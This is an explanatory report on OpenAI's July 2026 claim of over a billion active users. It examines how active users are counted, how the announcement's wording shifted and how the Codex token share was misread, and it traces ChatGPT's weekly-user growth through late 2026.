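# OpenAI's one billion active users: how the July 2026 figure is counted, how it was reached and what it is worth

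## What OpenAI announced on July 31, 2026

On July 31, 2026, OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, said that its models reach over a billion active users and over two million businesses. The company was founded in 2015 but had no consumer product until it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and follow-ups in ordinary language. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) dates the release to November 30, 2022, three years and eight months before the announcement. OpenAI (2022) first offered ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users.

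By the summer of 2026 there were several ways to use OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT was still by far the most popular. Codex, released in April 2025, is an agent that opens files, runs commands and changes code by itself once a user gives it a task. It began as a tool for programmers, but *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found people also using it to draft documents and analyze data. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on July 9, 2026 (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026), puts the same technology inside ChatGPT for office tasks. It collects material from a user's apps and turns it into spreadsheets, slides or documents, working for hours if necessary. Developers use the API to build the models into their own software, and they pay by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) in which models read and write. People who use such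 software may never open anything with OpenAI's name on it.

An active user is a user identifier, such as an account login, with some qualifying activity in a stated period. The period is usually a day, a week or a month, and the choice greatly affects the count. Suppose one person uses ChatGPT every day, another only on Sundays and a third once a month. The daily count is one on most weekdays, the weekly count is two in most weeks, and the monthly count is three. A product's monthly count is always at least as high as its weekly count, which is always at least as high as its daily count. The charts in OpenAI's June 30 research post, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), count users as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month.

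### One sentence in an essay about costs

The two figures come from *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. The essay is mostly about falling prices and the case for investing in more computing power. In the second half, Friar argues that OpenAI learns from how people use its products and that the scale of this learning matters. She then writes the sentence that made the news, which begins "Our models now reach more than one billion active users" and puts the number of businesses at over two million.

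Friar doesn't say what period the count covers or when the total passed a billion, and doesn't define "active" or "business". The announcement also has no note on method, although OpenAI's research post of June 30 has notes on samples and exclusions under its charts.

The most serious omission is the period over which users were counted, but other evidence suggests it was a week. OpenAI normally reports weekly users, which makes its totals hard to compare with those of nearly any other large consumer product, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on X that nearly a billion people used ChatGPT and Codex each week, according to Telecom Live's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*. Days before Friar's essay came out, Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s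 ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reported from internal information that the chatbot was close to a billion weekly users. A monthly count would very probably have passed a billion well before then.

Still, this is an inference, and few readers of the news would have known they needed to make it. The Yeshiva World's *AI Milestone* (2026) was unusual in telling readers that OpenAI had not said whether the figure counted weekly or monthly users.

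Friar's next claim is also looser than the research behind it. Friar writes that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many "kinds of work". The finding comes from the June 30 post, where OpenAI wrote of "distinct tasks", which may have nothing to do with work. A classifier sorted messages into 53 categories, and the researchers counted how many of these each user had tried so far, a running total that cannot fall. The data also covered only individual plans and excluded anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. Friar (2026) repeated the finding in *The Work Now Within Reach* on September 8, this time using the phrase "distinct tasks".

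### How the wording moved

OpenAI repeated the figure of one billion active users at least four times in the next six weeks. The figure appeared on August 6 in *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026), a post from OpenAI Signals, the economic research team's published data on how people use ChatGPT. It appeared again on August 13, when OpenAI (2026) announced the appointment of Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer, and on August 31 in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026), which is about advertising in ChatGPT. Friar's September essay also repeated it.

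| Text | What the users use | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 31 | "our models" | active users | none |
| OpenAI, August 6 | ChatGPT | people | none |
| OpenAI, August 13 | "our products" | active users | a week |
| OpenAI, August 31 | ChatGPT | active users | a week |
| Friar, September 8 | "our products" | active users | a week |

The number is "more than one billion" throughout, but the strength of the claim varies with the wording. "Our models" is the broadest of the three subjects in the first column, because people can use a model through another company's app. "Our products" suggests things that OpenAI itself runs, although the company also sells the API as a product. "ChatGPT" is the narrowest, so a billion users of ChatGPT alone is a stronger claim than a billion users of everything OpenAI makes.

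Adding "weekly" makes the claim stronger again. If ChatGPT alone had more than a billion weekly users at the end of August, then OpenAI's models had at least that many weekly and monthly users, however Friar's sentence is read. This doesn't show what Friar was counting on July 31. Friar could have been using a broader total, and a weekly total could have passed a billion only in the two weeks before August 13. Given what Palazzolo and Woo reported, the difference would be small.

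The change from "users" to "people" is harder to defend. Someone with one account for home and another for the office counts as two active users. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on a phone and a laptop may also be counted twice, because the only identifier is then a browser cookie. The count can also be too low, as when a family shares a login. In December, when OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's own study acknowledges duplicates from multiple accounts, devices and cookies. The phrase "More than 1 billion people" in the August 6 post takes no account of any of this. The billion also doesn't come from the data in that post, which cover messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and are presented as shares and rankings, without a total number of users.

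Even the August 13 announcement, which has the most careful wording for the count, is looser further down, where Rajic praises products that "more than one billion people already love". After the user and business figures, OpenAI also adds "twice as many as a year ago", which could grammatically apply to both. It presumably applies only to businesses. If users had doubled in the year to August 2026, there would have been roughly 500 million in August 2025, but OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users that October, as Mobile Dev Memo noted. So large a rise in two months is hard to believe.

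Journalists also replaced "active users" with "people", and did so sooner than OpenAI. By August 3, TechRepublic had reported in *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) that "more than 1 billion people" were using the models, a few paragraphs above the original quotation about active users. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* could be misread as a count of daily users. Friar's essay includes a figure for how many more messages people send per day as they get used to ChatGPT, but not for how many people use it daily.

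### Which products the count covers

Many reports said the one billion figure covers ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Friar does not list these products when she gives the number. The list seems to have entered the coverage through the news agency AFP.

B360's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), a short AFP item, quotes the essay and lists no products. B360 is a Nepalese site, so its time stamp of 11:18 pm would be 17:33 UTC if it is local time. Nieuws.nl's *ChatGPT-moederbedrijf OpenAI telt meer dan 1 miljard gebruikers* (2026), a Dutch version credited to AFP and the Dutch agency ANP, appeared at 17:49 UTC and includes all three products. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) followed nine minutes later with AFP's longer English story. In the text at CTV News, AFP states that the figure "covers all of its artificial intelligence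 (AI) interfaces" and names the three.

They don't attribute this to anyone. A spokesperson may have told them, or they may have inferred it from the essay, where Friar mentions demand "across ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API" shortly before giving the count. If so, AFP left out the API. The Yeshiva World reported, also without a source, that the billion includes "APIs, and other products". TechRepublic listed only the first three products.

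AFP's list hardly affects the size of the total. OpenAI said on July 9 that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. Even if none of them also used ChatGPT, they would add about half a percent to a billion. ChatGPT Work is part of ChatGPT, so its users are already ChatGPT users.

Including the API could matter much more. If a shop builds a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's models, the shop's customers are in some sense users of the model, but OpenAI's customer is the developer, and it is unclear how OpenAI would count the shop's customers. In September Friar wrote that developers "extend our reach further" by building applications. This suggests that their users are additional to the billion, though the sentence is too general to prove it. The August 31 wording is better evidence because it puts ChatGPT alone at over a billion.

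### Codex and the 99.8 percent

Just after the user count, Friar writes that Codex now accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens, the text that the models generate, "across OpenAI". Because the essay is about customers and demand, readers could easily take this to mean that Codex produces nearly everything OpenAI's models write for the world, and that the share from the chatbot with a billion users is negligible.

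The number describes token use by OpenAI's own staff. It appeared five weeks earlier in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which refers to tokens "generated within OpenAI". In the research paper behind that post, Johnston and colleagues report that, as of June 11, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The calculation excludes the API. Friar was one of the paper's reviewers. The "now" in the July essay refers to a figure that was by then seven weeks old.

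In the paper, Codex's share was much lower among customers, at 63.3% for users on organizations' plans and 16.5% for users on individual plans. The combined share for the two groups must fall between those percentages, so 99.8% cannot be a figure for customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar share, 64%, for enterprise customers in June.

Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organizational users. Codex users are few but generate a lot of text, because an agent working through a long task writes far more than a chatbot answering a question.

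The same effect inflates the figure for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI put Codex's share at a little over 85% for the average worker there. Both numbers can be true. If an engineer generates a million tokens in a week, all with Codex, and a colleague generates a thousand, half of them with Codex, the average of their shares is 75%, but Codex's share of their combined tokens is 99.95%. By June, the heaviest users on OpenAI's staff, at the 99th percentile, regularly ran more than 60 hours of Codex work in a single day by having several agents work at once.

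OpenAI's employees can also use the models without limits. Johnston and colleagues call the company "an unusually favorable environment" for agents and write that its usage is not typical of organizations today but may offer a view of the future.

In June, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) correctly reported the 99.8% figure as Codex's share of OpenAI employees' tokens. After Friar's essay, TechRepublic wrote that Codex accounts for 99.8% of OpenAI's "weekly output tokens across the company", which could mean either employees' tokens or all of OpenAI's tokens.

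## How an active user is counted

The July figure came without a counting method. The closest thing to one is a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) released in September 2025. According to Radar Digital's description of the footnote, the researchers count people who log in by their distinct login credentials and people who don't by cookies, small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. They acknowledge that the total can be higher than the number of people.

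The footnote is about ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI may have changed its method since then, and Radar Digital says it is unclear whether the old one still fully applies. But there is no fuller public account of the headline number, so the footnote is the best place to start.

### From a message to a total

In its Signals data, OpenAI counts users as active only if they have sent a message. It hasn't said whether its headline totals follow the same rule. Counting everyone who opens the app would give a higher number. Apple, for instance, reports "weekly active visitors" to its App Store, which suggests that it includes people who only browse.

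The rule is harder to apply when ChatGPT works automatically. Users can schedule tasks, such as a news summary every morning. Someone who set one up in June and has typed nothing since would be inactive in July if OpenAI counts only messages that people send. If it counts any activity on the account, they would be active every week until they cancelled the task.

OpenAI then has to attach the action to an identifier, which is the account for people who are logged in, whichever device they use, and the cookie for everyone else. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024. Radar Digital notes that the paper distinguishes authenticated users from total active users, so the researchers evidently had separate numbers for the two groups, but OpenAI publishes only the combined total.

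OpenAI counts active users over a seven-day period. Mobile Dev Memo identifies only one other consumer technology product of this size with a published weekly figure, Apple's App Store. Apple publishes that figure only occasionally, and a June 2025 paper put it at 813 million weekly visitors.

OpenAI's choice of week is less clear. The number of users in the past seven days changes every day, and it presumably dips when schools and offices close. OpenAI could announce the figure for the latest week, the figure for the best week so far or an average of several weeks. The best week's figure would be accurate but higher than a typical week's.

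The short period has the advantage of limiting double counting. A person with two accounts counts twice only if they use both in the same seven days. A person who clears their cookies counts again only if they visit without logging in both before and after clearing them that week. Both are more likely over a month, so a monthly total would probably overstate the number of people by more.

Someone who sends 200 messages from a phone, a tablet and a laptop counts as one user if they log in to the same account on all three. Duplicates are harder to remove when the identifiers differ, such as when someone asks a question on Monday without logging in, then logs in on Wednesday in the same browser. OpenAI could use the browser's cookie to merge those two records. It could also look for accounts that share a phone number or a payment card. The footnote's rule, as Radar Digital reports it, includes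 no such matching, and the researchers warn about multiple accounts, so at least some duplicates remain in the total.

Last, OpenAI adds up the identifiers. It hasn't said whether the billion includes employees on business plans, many of whom presumably also have a personal account. People who use both ChatGPT and Codex can do so with one account, so OpenAI can count them once by comparing account numbers. If it adds the two products' totals instead, it counts them twice, though Codex had too few users in July for this to change the total much.

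### The narrower count in OpenAI Signals

OpenAI defines its users more precisely in Signals. The growth charts in its June 30 post include only people who sent a message in the seven days before a month began, so each monthly figure describes one week. The January figure covers December 25 to 31, when many people are on holiday. Someone who uses ChatGPT only around the middle of each month is never counted.

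The post covers only individual plans. OpenAI also leaves out users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, although some people there probably get access by disguising their location. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists Codex and the enterprise and education products among the exclusions from that quarter's Signals data.

Logged-out users are probably missing too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) describes a dataset of messages sent within accounts on the four individual plans, and logged-out users aren't using an account. This is an inference, because the notes under the June 30 growth charts don't mention logged-out users.

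A Signals total would therefore be smaller than the headline total. A 16-year-old, a student who uses ChatGPT only through a university's plan and a person with no account could all be among the billion, but Signals would exclude them. Outsiders can't calculate the difference because OpenAI doesn't publish a Signals total.

The data on what people use ChatGPT for come from a still smaller group. In its February introduction to Signals, OpenAI (2026) says it excludes people who opted out of having their conversations used to train models. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, for data up to December 2025, also excludes deleted conversations and the messages of banned or deactivated accounts. One passage limits the data to accounts with a declared age of at least 18, but another removes only users who say they are under 18, which would keep accounts with no stated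 age.

The NBER paper has a similar gap between its total and its sample. Its 700 million weekly users include people who were logged out, but the researchers classified only conversations from logged-in adults, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The sample was also limited to consumer plans. OpenAI's post about the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, mentions the 1.5 million conversations and the 700 million users close together, so a reader could easily assume that the conversations represent all of the users.

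### What raises the count and what lowers it

Second accounts raise the count of active users. People can use them to keep work and home apart, and free users who reach ChatGPT's usage limit on one account can switch to another instead of waiting or paying. If someone sends messages from both accounts in the same week, both count.

Using several devices raises the count only for people who are logged out on at least one of them, and clearing cookies raises it only for logged-out users. A private browsing window discards its cookies when it closes, so someone who opens ChatGPT in a new private window each day without logging in could count as seven users in a week.

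Automated accounts add users who aren't people. A spammer might run thousands of accounts from a script, and each would count as active if it sent one message a week. OpenAI removed banned accounts from its sample of messages, so it can identify the ones it has caught. It hasn't said whether it also removes them from the headline total, which would still include any automated accounts it hasn't detected.

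Sharing lowers the count. Two people who share a Plus subscription count as one user, as do all the colleagues who use a small office's single login. Thirty people who use ChatGPT on a library computer without logging in also count as one user if the computer keeps its cookies. Sharing is probably more common where phones and subscriptions are expensive relative to incomes.

As Radar Digital reports it, the researchers' warning is only about overcounting. The net error is probably in that direction, because opening a second account is easier than sharing one, and people have little reason to share when accounts are free. But no one, including OpenAI, has published an estimate of any of these errors.

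Even the NBER paper sometimes treats users as people. In the abstract, Chatterji and colleagues write that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The world has a little under six billion adults, so 700 million users would be about 12% of them if each user were a different adult. The 10% figure leaves some room for duplicates and teenagers, whether or not the researchers intended it to.

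### People who use the models through other companies' apps

Friar's word "reach" could include people who use the models only through another company's app. The Chinese translation in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) is no clearer, because its verb means "cover", which fits this broad reading at least as well.

OpenAI would find it hard to count these people. When a shop's software sends a question to the API, the request carries the shop's key, so OpenAI can see which customer to charge but usually not who typed the question. Developers can attach a coded identifier for each user, which helps OpenAI trace abuse, but they don't have to. A person who uses three such apps would have three unrelated codes, which OpenAI could not easily link.

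A count of logins and cookies would leave these people out, so if the billion includes them, part of it must be an estimate or a sum with a great many duplicates.

The footnote's two rules don't cover some people who use ChatGPT itself. From December 2024, for example, Apple's assistant Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT for someone who had no ChatGPT account. This person was using ChatGPT without a login or a browser cookie.

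### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how much these errors could matter. All the numbers below are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

Suppose OpenAI counts 1 billion weekly users, made up of 900 million accounts and 100 million cookies. Suppose also that:

- 5% of the accounts are second accounts, whose owners OpenAI has already counted
- 40% of the cookies belong to people it has already counted, through an account or another cookie
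- 2% of the accounts have two people using them, and the second person appears nowhere else in the count

Removing the second accounts cuts 900 million users to 855 million, and removing the duplicate cookies cuts 100 million to 60 million. Adding the 18 million people who were not counted because they share accounts gives 855 + 60 + 18 = 933 million people, about 7% fewer than the number of users.

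As a formula, the number of people is

$$P = A(1 - d + s) + C(1 - r)$$

where $A$ is the number of accounts, $C$ the number of cookies, $d$ the share of accounts that are second accounts, $s$ the share of accounts that two people use, and $r$ the share of cookies that are duplicates. Automated accounts would come off in the same way as second accounts, so they can be part of $d$.

| Assumption changed | People, in millions |
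|---|---|
| None | 933 |
| 10% of accounts are second accounts | 888 |
| 80% of cookies are duplicates | 893 |
| No accounts are shared | 915 |
| 10% of accounts are shared | 1,005 |
| 700 million accounts and 300 million cookies | 859 |
| The same, and 80% of cookies are duplicates | 739 |

With 900 million accounts, a change of one percentage point in $d$ or $s$ moves the result by 9 million people, while one point in $r$ moves it by only 1 million. But $r$ is far less certain. A rate of 80% is plausible for cookies, since many people use ChatGPT logged out on one device and logged in on another, whereas 80% of accounts could be second accounts only if nearly everyone had several.

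The mix of accounts and cookies affects the result most. In the example, an account represents 0.97 people on average and a cookie only 0.6, so every 100 million users counted by cookie rather than by account lower the result by 37 million. With 300 million cookies, the duplicate rate also has three times as much effect as with 100 million, which is why the last row is so low.

The count can also be too low, because some people share an account. If about 9.4% of accounts had a second user, these uncounted people would offset the duplicate accounts, and the true number of people would be about one billion.

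By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. With the proportions of the original example, that would be about 1.12 billion people. At the same error rates, the number of people would be below a billion only if cookies made up more than about 37% of the total, or roughly 443 million. Nothing published rules this out, though it would mean that more than a third of ChatGPT's weekly users weren't logged in. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of weekly users who have an account.

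### The December 2026 dispute

OpenAI announced the 1.2 billion figure at DevDay, its developer conference, in September. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, repeated it at an event in New York on November 2, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

On December 4, social media posts drew attention to the NBER paper's footnote, and FourWeekMBA, a business website, wrote about it. The critics were right that 1.2 billion users might be fewer than 1.2 billion people, but the footnote had already been public for almost fifteen months. As Radar Digital describes them, the posts contained no new data on the size of the error.

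Radar Digital points out that OpenAI had begun quoting the number to advertisers, more than 100,000 of whom had used its advertising platform by October 21. Duplicate accounts matter to advertisers because they often want to know how many different people saw an ad. If one person sees it on two accounts, a count of accounts includes that person twice. The audience for advertising is smaller than 1.2 billion in any case, because OpenAI shows ads only on the Free and Go plans.

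Radar Digital's article includes no reply from OpenAI. It mentions a Bloomberg report from the same day that Greg Brockman had told employees to prioritize a financial measure, based on the present value of future revenue, over the number of active users. The article gives no evidence that this instruction was a response to the criticism, and a company would be unlikely to change its main internal measure because of a day of posts.

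Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately inflated the number. Counting logins and cookies is an ordinary way to measure a website's audience, and its weaknesses are well known. OpenAI's own staff also published the warning, which is some evidence against a cover-up. The more reasonable complaint is that OpenAI often quotes the total, sometimes as a number of "people", without repeating the warning or saying whether it still uses the same method.

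It is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out users in its public totals, and the answer could affect the figure's history as well as its level. It can't have done so before April 2024, because until then everyone needed an account. It had probably done so by the summer of 2025. Radar Digital reports that the paper's total, which includes logged-out users, was above 700 million at the end of July 2025. On August 4, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it was "on track to reach 700M weekly active users" that week (quoted in Willison, 2025). The two figures are so close that Turley was very likely using the same total, unless there were very few logged-out users.

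If so, OpenAI added logged-out users to the public figures during those sixteen months. Turley also said that the number was up from 500 million at the end of March and had grown fourfold in a year. If the earlier totals included only people with accounts, some of this growth, though perhaps only a small part, came from a wider definition. But OpenAI may have included logged-out users from the first day it allowed them, in which case none of the growth came from a change in definition.

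## How ChatGPT grew to a billion weekly users

OpenAI's executives announce user totals irregularly, in keynotes, interviews and funding announcements, usually after the count has passed a round number, so anyone tracing ChatGPT's growth has to piece it together from about a dozen statements.

### The published totals

The earliest figure is one million users, which ChatGPT reached five days after launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on Twitter on December 5, 2022. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) describes the million as sign-ups. Sign-ups include people who tried ChatGPT once and never came back, so this figure isn't comparable with the later weekly totals.

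Many histories next cite 100 million monthly users in January 2023, sometimes as if OpenAI had announced the figure. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated it from Similarweb's web traffic data. OpenAI first announced 100 million users ten months later, on November 6, 2023, when Altman said at DevDay that ChatGPT had that many *weekly* users. A product normally has fewer weekly users than monthly ones, so either ChatGPT grew during 2023 or the UBS estimate was too high, even though a chart joining the two figures shows no growth.

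OpenAI has twice confirmed the November 2023 figure of 100 million weekly users. In August 2024 it reported more than 200 million, twice as many as the previous November (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*). Altman also used 100 million as the 2023 baseline in a 2025 keynote, according to Willison's live summary (2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*).

The 2025 totals for weekly users are mostly consistent. Fortune (2025) attributes the February figure of 400 million to a company spokesperson, and OpenAI had reported 300 million the previous December. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* reports 500 million at the end of March and 700 million in August, and Turley gave the same August figure that month. OpenAI (2025) reported 800 million on the page for its October conference. 문 differs from these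 sources by giving 500 million for August 2025, a figure that was four months old by then.

In February 2026, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported around 900 million weekly users. OpenAI (2026) still put the total at "more than 900 million" on March 31, when it announced a $122 billion funding round, and expected to reach a billion soon. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) mentions a billion users in June, but that count is monthly, so it doesn't belong in a weekly series.

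OpenAI gave the 1.2 billion figure in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on September 29, 2026. The latest figure, from a press briefing on personal AI agents, is more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. DoNews relayed it from Bloomberg on December 3 in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

| Date | Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 5, 2022 | 1 million | registered users | Altman; 문 |
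| Jan 2023 | 100 million | monthly users, outside estimate | UBS |
| Nov 6, 2023 | 100 million | weekly users | Altman; Willison |
| Aug 29, 2024 | 200 million | weekly users | Willison |
| Dec 2024 | 300 million | weekly users | Fortune |
| Feb 20, 2025 | 400 million | weekly users | Fortune |
| Mar 31, 2025 | 500 million | weekly users | Digital Watch |
| Aug 4, 2025 | 700 million | weekly users | Turley; Digital Watch |
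| Oct 6, 2025 | 800 million | weekly users | OpenAI |
| Feb 27, 2026 | 900 million | weekly users | eWeek |
| Jul 31, 2026 | 1 billion | active users, no period given | OpenAI |
| Sep 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | weekly users | OpenAI |
| Dec 3, 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | weekly users | DoNews |

The calculations below use the July figure as a weekly count, for the reasons given earlier. They also date each total to the day OpenAI announced it, although the company may have reached some of them a little earlier.

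### How fast the total grew

There are two useful ways to measure the pace. One is the number of users added per month. The other is the doubling time, which is how long the total would take to double if it kept growing by the same percentage each month. If a total rises from $N_1$ to $N_2$ in $t$ months, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln (N_2 / N_1)}$$

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to a billion in July 2026, a rate at which they would double in about 30 months. The two figures are 9.8 months apart.

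| Period | Users added | Added per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Aug 2024 | 100 million | 10 million | 10 months |
| Aug 2024 to Feb 2025 | 200 million | 35 million | 6 months |
| Feb to Mar 2025 | 100 million | 78 million | 4 months |
| Mar to Oct 2025 | 300 million | 48 million | 9 months |
| Oct 2025 to Jul 2026 | 200 million | 20 million | 30 months |
| Jul to Sep 2026 | 200 million | 100 million | 7.5 months |

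ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users to 200 million in about ten months, to 400 million in another six and to 800 million in another seven and a half. Doubling from 500 million to a billion took 16 months.

ChatGPT added about 48 million users a month from March to August 2025, and the same from August to October. The pace then fell by more than half, to about 21 million a month until late February 2026 and 20 million a month from then until the end of July.

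The February to March 2025 row is the least reliable because its two totals are only 39 days apart, so rounding has a large effect on the monthly pace. OpenAI said it had passed 400 million in February. If the true number was 420 million, the pace falls from 78 million a month to 62 million.

### What drove the growth

None of the announcements of these totals breaks the growth down by cause. Most explanations rely on a launch having come shortly before a rise, which is weak evidence because the totals are months apart and OpenAI launches products often.

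In April 2024, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account, which very plausibly brought in people who wouldn't have bothered to register. But the user totals on either side of the change are from five months before and five months after it, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether growth sped up in April. OpenAI also gave free users a much better model, GPT-4o, in May. And if the company started counting logged-out users during this period, part of the rise could come from the change in counting.

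OpenAI was more specific about its API that summer, saying that usage had doubled since the release of GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model. That model was only about five weeks old, so Willison wondered whether the company meant this, and Olivier Godement, who ran the API product, confirmed that it did. This doesn't prove that the cheaper model caused the doubling, but a change over the five weeks after a known release is far better evidence than two totals almost ten months apart. However, API usage does not measure the number of people using ChatGPT.

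#### Image generation in spring 2025

The best-supported cause of the growth is the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. People used it to redraw their photos in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki and shared the results widely. On March 31, Altman wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in the previous hour; its first million had taken five days. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million users had made over 700 million images within days of the launch.

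This is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates, because the surge was sudden and a large share of users demonstrably used the new feature. It is still incomplete, because Lightcap's 130 million must have included many people who already used ChatGPT, and neither executive said how many of the newcomers were still using it a month later.

OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users only six days after the image feature launched, which also limits how much of the rise the feature can explain. ChatGPT had been adding about 39 million users a month over the winter. At that rate, it would have had a little over 440 million at launch and needed nearly 60 million more in six days, or about ten million a day. That is possible, given the million users Altman said it added in one hour, but growth may well have picked up before the launch too.

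It is also unclear whether the images caused the growth of the following six months. If a viral craze had been the main cause, growth should have slowed after the spring, but ChatGPT was still adding users at the same rate in September. The craze may have brought in users at first, and later growth may have come from something steadier, such as people recommending ChatGPT to each other or students returning in the autumn. People were still making 1.5 billion images a week in November 2026, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, as reported by IT之家.

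Some claims from that spring were exaggerated or badly explained. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Altman had suggested the user base had doubled in a few weeks and that about one in ten people in the world used OpenAI's systems. One in ten would be about 800 million people. OpenAI had just reported 500 million weekly users and reported 700 million in August, so the weekly total can't have reached 800 million in April unless it then fell by 100 million. Altman may have meant a monthly total or some other measure that did double.

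#### The Go plan and growth in poorer countries

ChatGPT Go is a cheap subscription with higher usage limits than the free plan. OpenAI introduced it in India in August 2025 and offered it worldwide in January 2026. Go could have brought in users in countries where the Plus plan is expensive, as some people claim it did, but only indirectly, because anyone who couldn't afford Plus could already use ChatGPT for free and be counted as an active user. For instance, Go's marketing may have attracted new people, or subscribers may have used ChatGPT in weeks when they otherwise wouldn't have.

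The worldwide launch of Go coincided with faster growth in paying users but no visible change in the total number of users. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and said that "subscriber momentum accelerated meaningfully" at the start of the year, eWeek reported. The total number of users was growing slowly at the time.

Go reached India in August 2025, months before most other countries, so OpenAI could test whether the plan increased user growth by comparing growth in India before and after that date with growth in similar countries that didn't have Go yet. It hasn't published such a comparison. In a June 2026 research post, OpenAI mentioned the free and Go plans next to a chart of growth in less developed countries, but did not claim that the plans caused the growth.

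The chart groups countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Since July 2023, weekly users have grown fastest in countries with lower scores and, by continent, in Africa and Asia. But these are relative increases, which can be large where few people used ChatGPT to begin with. If one group of countries went from 2 million users to 40 million and another from 50 million to 300 million, the first would have grown faster, but the second would have added more than six times as many users. OpenAI hasn't published the totals that would show how much of the billion came from poorer countries. Those totals still wouldn't explain why the new users started using ChatGPT.

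#### Images 2.0 in April 2026

OpenAI released a new version of its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, but the user totals show little sign of a repeat of the previous spring's growth. In early 2025 the count rose by 100 million in 39 days. A similar rise from April 2026 would have taken ChatGPT past a billion weekly users by early June at the latest, but it was still just short of a billion in late July, according to the company's internal figures.

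The new generator may have had a smaller effect. There is no total between the end of March and late July, so nobody can say whether growth was steady or came in a burst in April.

### The missed target

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, Palazzolo and Woo reported in The Information on July 28, 2026, three days before Friar's essay. ChatGPT was then about to reach that target, seven months late.

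OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 looked ambitious even before growth slowed. On October 6, it had 800 million and needed to add about 71 million a month, but it had been adding 48 million. At that pace, ChatGPT would have reached a billion in about the second week of February 2026, roughly six weeks late. The slowdown after October accounts for the other five and a half months of delay. At that winter's actual pace, ChatGPT would have ended 2025 with about 860 million.

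Journalists mostly blamed competition. TNW names Google's Gemini and cheaper Chinese models, and 문 names Google and Anthropic, particularly Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. AFP's story, carried by CTV News, cites American media as saying that OpenAI faced stronger rivals after February. None of these reports includes data on people who left ChatGPT or chose another chatbot.

Competition probably did play some part, but the weekly total is a poor measure of it, because someone who asks Gemini nine questions in a week and ChatGPT one is still an active ChatGPT user. To lower the count, a rival has to keep people away from ChatGPT for a whole week or win over newcomers before they try it. Google is well placed to win over newcomers because it can show them Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine. Anthropic seems unlikely to have had much effect on a total this large, because its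 strength is in coding and business use.

The dates also don't fully fit AFP's account, in which competition began to affect ChatGPT's growth after late February 2026. Growth had already slowed sharply by then, and between February and July it continued at almost exactly the same pace as between October and February.

TNW also points out that growth is harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million. The people most interested in a chatbot presumably started using one early, and those who remain are harder to persuade or have poor internet access. This must eventually be true, but if ChatGPT had been running out of new users, growth should have declined gradually and stayed slow. Instead, it fell by more than half around October, held steady for nine months and then picked up.

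### The jump to 1.2 billion

Instead, the total rose by 200 million in the 60 days from July 31 to September 29, 2026, five times the previous pace. Rounding explains only part of this acceleration. If ChatGPT had 1.02 billion weekly users at the end of July and OpenAI rounded 1.15 billion up to 1.2 billion in September, ChatGPT would still have added about 66 million a month, more than three times as many as before.

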